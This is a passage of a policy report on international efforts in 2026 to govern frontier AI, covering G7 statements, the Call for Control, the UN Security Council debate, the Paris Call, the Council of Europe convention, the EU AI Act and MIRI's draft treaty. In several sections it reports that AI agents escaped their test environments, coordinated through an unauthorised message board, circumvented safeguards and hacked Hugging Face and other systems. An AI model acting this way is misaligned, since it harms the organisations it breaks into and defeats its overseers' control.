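The other two are the Cyber Expert Group, which deals with finance, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the G7 foreign ministers' track. This division works well enough for routine business but could slow the response in an emergency. If an AI agent broke into banks in several countries, cybersecurity agencies would investigate the method, financial supervisors would try to keep payments working, and foreign ministries might need to approach the government of the developer's home country. Each could have information the others lacked.

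In October the ministers considered setting up a dedicated high-level group to link these channels, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. The chair's statement presents the group as one of several options and does not specify who would sit on it, who could call a meeting or whether government evaluators would take part.

The ministers therefore decided very little on 20 October. They discussed developers' measures and the high-level group but did not adopt any measures or create the group. Governments could start using the existing bodies without further agreement, but the statement sets no task or deadline for them.

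### Why a chair's statement carries less weight

When ministers adopt a declaration, each government accepts its wording, and others can later hold that government to it. A chair's statement is the presiding country's account of a discussion, so a member that dislikes a passage can reply that it never agreed to it. Neither text is legally binding, but the political difference matters in a forum that has no other way to make members keep their promises.

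The table compares the main texts of 2026.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Dangers of AI that it names |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ministers' declaration, 29 May | All G7 members | Design flaws, security vulnerabilities, and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities |
| Leaders' growth statement, 17 June | All G7 leaders, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | "Potential risks", including in finance |
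| Statement on frontier models, 20 October | Issued by France as chair | Cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and similar kinds of misuse |
| Foreign ministers' declaration, 9–10 November | All G7 members | Misuse for cyberattacks and other crimes, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Loss of control appears only in the text that the members did not formally adopt. Perhaps at least one government would have objected to it in a declaration, or perhaps nobody wanted to spend months negotiating a text for a short online meeting. Either way, the chair's format let France put the subject on record without getting every member to approve the wording.

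The November declaration shows that concern about misuse by hostile groups had the firmest support in the October discussion. The G7 (2026) foreign ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief adopted it after meeting in Paris. According to the summary in *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb*, an Azerbaijani news report from Day.Az, they warned that hostile states and other groups could misuse advanced models, and added nuclear weapons to the dangers that the digital ministers had named in May. The summary does not mention loss of control or the high-level group. G7 governments seem to agree more easily on threats from their enemies than on the dangers of their own companies' models.

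### Exercises for AI-driven cyberattacks

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors made the year's most concrete plan when they met in Bangkok on 15 October and agreed to hold "tabletop" exercises on frontier AI. In these exercises, officials work through a hypothetical crisis and decide what they would do at each point, without touching real systems.

Finance authorities will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks to test whether their existing procedures work, a Japanese finance ministry official told reporters. They will use the results to revise their crisis manuals. The Indian Express reported that private banks may take part in some of the simulations. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

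The exercises fit the leaders' requests from Evian, but there was also pressure from elsewhere. That week the International Monetary Fund had warned that an AI-enabled attack on a critical service at a financial institution could undermine confidence. The Bank of England was working with banks on how to recover from a severe attack, because they could no longer assume their defences would hold.

These exercises will test governments and banks rather than AI models. This makes them much easier to organise, because no developer has to grant access and no country has to reveal how it tests a model. Finance ministries can also act on the results directly. If an exercise shows that two central banks would give the public contradictory advice, they can fix that without passing a law or asking a company for help.

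The exercises still depend indirectly on model evaluations, because officials who write a scenario have to decide how fast the imaginary attacker works and which defences it can defeat. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated company network, for example, would be a better basis for this than guesswork, although a real bank would be better defended. Finance officials will need evaluators' help to avoid preparing for an attack that is unrealistically weak or strong. The published details don't mention a role for AISI, CAISI or the Network.

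### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Because the G7 has no secretariat, each presidency has considerable freedom to choose which subjects to continue. The high-level group is particularly easy to drop, since it is only an option in a French statement. If France does not persuade the other members to create it by the end of December, the United States can ignore the idea without breaking any promise.

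The United States also hosted the G20, a larger group of major economies, in 2026, which gives some evidence of what the American government will want. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reports that G20 innovation ministers, meeting in North Carolina that September, called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder innovation, including in AI. A G7 agreement on compulsory testing therefore seems unlikely in 2027, but the G7 ministers' idea of measures at every stage of development may survive as advice to companies.

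Work on cybersecurity has better prospects, because the Trump administration has its own programme for testing models' hacking abilities and the finance exercises impose no requirements on developers. The Hiroshima reports should also continue whatever the G7 presidency's priorities, because the OECD runs the Reporting Framework and companies already use it.

Access will be the hardest subject for an American chair, because the United States would be leading discussions among allies about models that its own government may prevent them from seeing. It is also the only member that can solve much of the problem. A promise to finish US reviews quickly enough for allied evaluators to test a model before release would help them more than anything the G7 agreed in 2026. The United States would give up little, since American officials would still see each model first.

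## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments published declarations on frontier AI without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which calls for mandatory testing before release and possibly a new international institution. France led the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments signed alongside companies, including major developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both texts are voluntary. The Call for Control makes stronger demands of developers than the Paris Call, but only political leaders have endorsed it.

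### What the Call for Control asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, is about a page long. It makes one request to companies, one to governments and one to the members of the United Nations.

The leaders called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent ...", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Despite the word "mandatory", the declaration is voluntary and addressed to companies rather than legislatures. A company can make testing compulsory under its own rules and later change those rules. Only a law could prevent that, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also did not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or has had enough access.

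Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Such access would help endorsers such as Kenya and Moldova, which cannot test every important model themselves. The leaders did not specify who would provide the evaluations or pay for them.

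The Call asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous, because the nuclear agency has inspectors and binding agreements with states. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call does not create an agency, specify any thresholds or set up compulsory testing.

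The plan to convene states could be very useful, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model now mostly decides for itself which governments to tell. With agreed thresholds, the same discovery would lead to a meeting. But governments promised at Seoul in 2024 to develop shared thresholds, and two years later companies were still using very different ones. States would also need the developer or an outside tester to tell them when a model crossed a threshold.

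### The incidents behind it

The leaders wrote, without naming a company, that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) links this passage to the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests.

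In the Hugging Face case, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform, according to a UN brief. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, summarises the brief in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), its account of the UN's main week of meetings.

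All of these models caused the damage during tests, so a rule that requires testing before release would not have prevented it. Such a rule could even cause more breaches if evaluators fail to isolate the models. The incidents better support the request for shared incident reports. For example, if OpenAI quickly explained how its agents had escaped, other developers and government evaluators could check their own test environments for the same weakness.

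The leaders also referred to warnings from scientists and executives about the pace of AI development, but did not call for it to slow down. Earlier that month, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for a slowdown, The Straits Times reports.

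### Who endorsed the Call

Twenty-two people endorsed the Call at its launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some accounts give higher totals, apparently because they count each signature as a separate country. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries plus the Commission.

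France is not on the list, as Stanciuc and The Jakarta Post both reported. French President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI at the General Assembly that week, and France chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject, but neither amounts to an endorsement of the Call. The Call remains open to other leaders, though there is no clear evidence that France has joined since.

Canada and Germany are the only G7 countries on the list. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, the five permanent members of the Security Council, are absent, as are India and Japan. The endorsers are home to a few developers of advanced models, such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but not to the companies behind the summer's incidents, so they cannot give one another access to those companies' unreleased models.

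The endorsers' influence comes mainly from their markets. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models and restrict them under the AI Act, and Australia has since announced a law requiring evaluation. If other endorsers passed similar laws, an American developer would find it costly to refuse all of them.

Critics of the Call wanted governments to use such powers immediately. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments were losing control of the companies rather than the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies could carry on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and thought the threat of prison or fines in the billions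 would soon change companies' behaviour.

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's calls for coordination but wanted more immediate action. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself.

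Spielkamp is right that existing laws can work faster than a new institution. But a hacking law usually applies only after a model has broken into a system, and other governments can't learn from it what the next model can do. Governments can enforce these laws while building a system for sharing test results. The Call would do harm only if leaders used the long discussion of an institution as an excuse to delay enforcement.

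### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

AI was already a major subject at the UN when the leaders launched the Call. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its proposal for an institution, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

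The UN already had two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue includes the United States, China and countries without a government evaluator, but it cannot require any of them to act.

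In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. It released its first thematic brief, on AI agents, on 21 September. The brief described the Hugging Face breach and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", a word Aguirre quotes.

The panel's brief came out about two months after the breach, which is fast for an international scientific body. It gave every UN member the same account of the breach, including those that could not have investigated it themselves. But the panel has no testing programme of its own and no right to see unreleased models, so it depends on what developers, government evaluators and other researchers share. Guterres encouraged frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, and its later briefs will be much more useful if they do.

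### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to convene a meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, though the Council had debated AI before, including under South Korea's presidency a year earlier (UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025)). France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that people can use to do harm.

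Four outside experts spoke to the Council, and some of their proposals were more specific than the Call. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

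Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, which OpenAI later signed, contains a condition this strict.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The company used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His account makes the argument for restricting defenders' access to American models look weaker.

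The United States rejected any new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted international bodies to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. He also argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. This is a good argument for giving more governments access to models, but the US government was making it harder for its allies to get that access.

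China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony by monopolising technology, and invited countries to join China's own AI governance initiative. China therefore supports international cooperation in principle but may not accept rules written by a mostly Western group of countries. Reports of the speech do not mention any offer to let foreign evaluators test Chinese models.

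France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should not outpace people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador replied that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and based on consensus. Such talks would leave out the companies that build the models and let any government block the outcome.

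Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for rigorous testing, more government visibility into what companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described AISI as working "hand in glove with the United States and the leading labs". The next day the press reported that the White House had asked to delay AISI's access to new models.

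Any permanent member can veto a Council resolution, so American opposition is enough to stop the Council from creating the institution the Call proposes. The General Assembly has no veto, so a majority there could create the institution, as it created the scientific panel. But an institution without American or Chinese cooperation would have few frontier models to examine.

The United States and China preferred to deal with each other directly. Their officials had discussed a channel for communicating about AI just before the General Assembly's main week, and President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the Council meeting. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two largest AI powers, but it gives other governments no right to learn about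 an incident that affects them.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace. Around 50 people took part, mostly by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists Altman, Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith among them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, although the United States did not sign the declaration.

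The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as earlier work, and contains three main commitments. Some details are firm promises, while others are conditional or are only acknowledgements that something would be useful.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Qualified or tentative wording |
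|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Establish the framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | The repository "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results |
| Accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut down models | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage |
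| Incident reporting and early warning | Governments offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | Signatories recognise the value of a common incident classification and timely sharing, and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |

None of the promises has a deadline.

The repository could be a clear improvement on the Hiroshima reports, which mostly describe company practices and rarely give test scores. The common framework is meant to cover misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. But signatories would publish only non-sensitive findings. Detailed results on biological weapons would probably stay secret, so the repository would contain least about some of the dangers that most concern governments.

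A standard format alone would not make scores comparable. In the Network's joint tests, changing the prompt or output limit was enough to change a model's score, so the repository would need to record these settings and the grading method. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable, and its 2026 guidance would be a sensible starting point.

The most valuable firm promise concerns shutting down models. It covers models in training and internal use as well as those customers already use, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare website before release. But the text does not specify what should trigger a shutdown or who can order one, so a company could build the mechanism and never use it.

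The promise also covers only operations the developer controls, so it excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers. Developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove these models' safeguards, for example through abliteration, which changes a model so that it no longer refuses requests.

The commitment to outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that withholds a model from AISI at the White House's request could argue that it is following an existing arrangement. The Paris Call does not require developers to test models before release or to give evaluators sufficient access. Seven weeks earlier, the Call for Control had asked for both.

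Another passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment applies to standards that those authorities have set or recognised, so it could give some extra support to governments with strict standards but adds little in a country where testing is voluntary.

The promises on incidents might not have prevented a delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach. The signatories want timely information on serious cyber and "AI control" incidents and on early signs of serious harm, but they do not define "timely" or require a company to inform the victim's government. Whistleblower protection may help more, because employees often know about an incident before any government does and could report it through a confidential channel even if their employer preferred to wait.

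### The Canadian and Dutch versions

Governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Canadian version is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Canadian version, 9 November | Dutch version, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, and Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
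| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| Areas that need immediate results | Transparency, incident reporting and risk management | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification |

The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes "verification", so the Canadian text may be an earlier draft. The word matters politically because it shows that the signatories consider it urgent for someone to check promises. It has little practical effect, since it appears in a list of shared priorities and the declaration sets up no verification procedure.

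The Dutch list is more recent, and the Canadian government had noted that it was still updating its own. The best current count is therefore nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies appear on both lists. Sakana AI, from Japan, is probably a tenth, since Stanciuc still included it on the evening of 10 November and no report mentions a withdrawal. The four civil society groups probably also remain supporters, because the Dutch list covers only governments and companies.

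Only five countries have signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany and the European Commission endorsed the Call for Control but are not on the Paris list, while France, Japan and the United Kingdom are only on the Paris list. All of the Network's ten members except the United States and South Korea have supported at least one of the texts.

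### The dispute over whether the Paris Call has teeth

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk, so signatories have not agreed on a level of danger at which a company must stop. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents but said that such promises had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up.

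The United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two leading AI powers. A company that did not sign may still allow outside testing. AISI, for example, was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. But the planned repository may contain nothing on some of the most capable models, including Google's.

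Macron defended the declaration as a response to a shared problem. He said everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. In his view, "the commitment of each" would guarantee safety. That does not answer the critics, who doubt that companies will keep voluntary commitments when doing so is expensive.

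The US government opposed global rules, so a binding international agreement that covered OpenAI and Anthropic was not realistic in November. France could publish a stronger text without these companies, as Finland and Norway had done, or accept weaker wording in return for their signatures. Accepting weaker wording was reasonable because some of the Paris Call's promises are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a public repository exists, whether companies have published findings in it and whether governments have opened channels for whistleblowers.

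CeSIA's criticism is strongest where the promises are hard to check. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has a working shutdown mechanism or has reported an incident in time. A company can also defend almost any refusal of outside testing by citing the words "where appropriate". Shared risk limits would have made the shutdown promise easier to check by specifying when a developer should use the mechanism.

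### First steps and Britain's plans for the G20

There is no public sign that the signatories have begun to implement the Paris Call, such as by opening the repository, agreeing on its format or announcing a common scale for incidents. The French presidency's announcement did not specify a timetable or any sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Less than a month has passed, so the lack of visible progress is not yet evidence of failure, but without deadlines it is hard to say when it would be.

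There is also no sign of formal UN negotiations on the institution that the Call for Control proposes. Australia's planned law would put part of the Call into practice by requiring companies to allow independent evaluation, though the Medicare breach was a more direct reason for the law.

Britain could take up some of this work when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office describes the aim as a single set of global principles and standards, with enough transparency and access to help governments prepare. The British plans also cover jobs, child protection, cyber security, biosecurity and financial stability. After the Paris meeting, Burnham offered to contribute AISI's expertise.

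The G20 has a large advantage over both declarations because its members include the United States, China and India. But it works by consensus, so any of them could block a demand for compulsory testing. The G20's innovation ministers had already opposed restrictive rules in September 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

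Britain will probably have to choose between a broad agreement with weak duties and a stronger one among fewer countries. More members might accept a common definition of a serious incident, with a time limit for warning affected governments, than would accept compulsory testing. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all asked the Security Council for better incident reporting, and the United States and China had already begun to discuss incidents with each other. Such an agreement could spare another government the three-month wait that Australia had, but it would not let AISI test a model before release.

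## Treaties: the Council of Europe convention and proposals for frontier AI

The two calls of autumn 2026 are voluntary, as are the earlier codes and company promises. One AI treaty exists, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require anyone to evaluate a frontier model. By late October 2026 it had not entered into force. A draft treaty that researchers published in 2025 is far stricter. It mainly limits computer chips and training, because states can check those more easily than they can check a model's capabilities.

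### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its treaty is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details to national law. Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), states commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, protecting democratic institutions and courts from its misuse, and giving people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights. Typical cases would involve software that helps decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or asylum.

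Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life, reflect how severe and likely the harm is, and include monitoring and written records. They must require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights.

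The testing clause is the closest the convention comes to frontier model evaluation. The convention does not mention frontier models, set a capability threshold or give any public body the right to examine a model. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says testing "may include" access for independent auditors, so a party can leave auditors out. A state could probably satisfy the clause by making its welfare agency check new software for bias. The state could also cite the convention as a reason to test whether models help people build biological weapons, since such weapons threaten the right to life, but the convention does not require such tests.

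The convention's explanatory report lists the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration among the texts the negotiators drew on, but they did not copy the code's call for independent external testing.

### What parties can leave out

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other private activity, including most of what frontier developers do, each party can either apply the convention's main principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or voluntary according to the explanatory report. Each party must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose to apply the duties to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. A government could therefore argue that its companies' voluntary Seoul commitments fulfil its binding duty under the convention.

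Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The convention still covers ordinary police work and civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But government tests of models' hacking and weapons skills exist largely to protect national security, so a party could probably keep the work of a body like AISI or CAISI outside the convention.

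The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion covers most work on unreleased models. The exception might apply to an incident like the Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI prototype reached private files, but a lawyer would have to argue this from very general wording.

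### Signatures and legal status

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate the convention: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have since signed. Australia is entitled to sign but has not. Singapore and China took no part in the negotiations, so they can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite them.

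The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United Kingdom and the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had not signed separately from the EU. Only the EU had ratified the convention; the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. Until the convention enters into force, signatories must avoid defeating its purpose but do not have to do what it requires.

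To enter into force, the convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if three members and one other signatory ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. The United States is unlikely to ratify, since the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI.

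The convention's follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, will discuss problems, make recommendations, exchange information and help settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have an independent body at home that oversees compliance. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice. In practice the system will resemble the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, except that governments will write the reports and will be legally required to do so.

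### The EU AI Act as binding law

The EU AI Act contains the kind of testing duty that the convention lacks. It applies directly in all 27 member states and covers foreign companies that put their models on the EU market. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations.

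Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

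The company can run these tests itself, and the Act does not require a government or another outsider to test every such model before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. When the Commission tests a model under its own powers, it can appoint outside experts and demand the access they need.

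The Act excludes military and national security uses, and it is less clear how far its duties apply to models that a company uses only internally. It also gives countries outside the EU no right to see test results. But unlike the convention, it specifies which models developers must test, who can check the work and what happens to a company that refuses.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds no new testing duty in Europe. It also gives the existing duty little protection, because a party may change its declaration at any time. The EU could therefore weaken the Act's testing rules and still comply if it dealt with the risks in some other way.

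### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using most existing AI.

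The limits depend on how much computing a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance notice, approved techniques, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

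The ban begins at a tenth of the training compute that puts a model in the AI Act's strictest group. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models but not substantially retrain them.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but they chose to limit the computing used in training because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a model's capabilities beforehand. A capability limit would often take effect only after a dangerous model existed, whereas inspectors can track computing use during a training run and stop the run in time.

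A limit on computing becomes less effective as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²² in 2029. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This ban is probably its most controversial part, because governments would have to monitor scientists as well as hardware.

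### How states would check and enforce the draft

Within 120 days, each country would have to place every large group of AI chips in a declared building that inspectors can visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model, but not one above the ban's threshold, unless training methods improved.

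Inspectors would check registers of chips, follow new ones from the factory to the data centre, and watch how owners use them. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the work an owner had declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. To detect banned research, they would interview scientists, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

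Part of this is realistic because one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and another, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed limit is 16, so inspectors would probably miss some clusters that the treaty covers.

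A technical body would run the inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus and would have to approve every surprise inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and probably also a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries watching each other with satellites and spies, and the technical body would give both of them everything it collects.

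A country that suspected a violation would first ask the other country for an explanation, which would be due within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could hack or bomb data centres to stop superintelligence, even in countries that had never joined the treaty. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

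This last power is hard to defend in law. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter ties that right to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows states to strike first. A country outside the treaty would also not have agreed to the rule that others were enforcing against it. The threat might deter a weak state, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would risk war between nuclear powers.

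The draft has also become dated. According to the draft, existing models in August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so it concentrates on preventing new ones. It also says that monitoring would have to become more intrusive if models improved first. A year later, AI agents were breaking into real computer systems, and a limit on new training would not stop the models behind them from running.

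Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. If they are right about the danger, the treaty's drawbacks may be worth accepting. Governments that are less worried can still use the draft as a list of what a strict treaty would need and the problems it would have to solve.

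### Nuclear safeguards as a precedent

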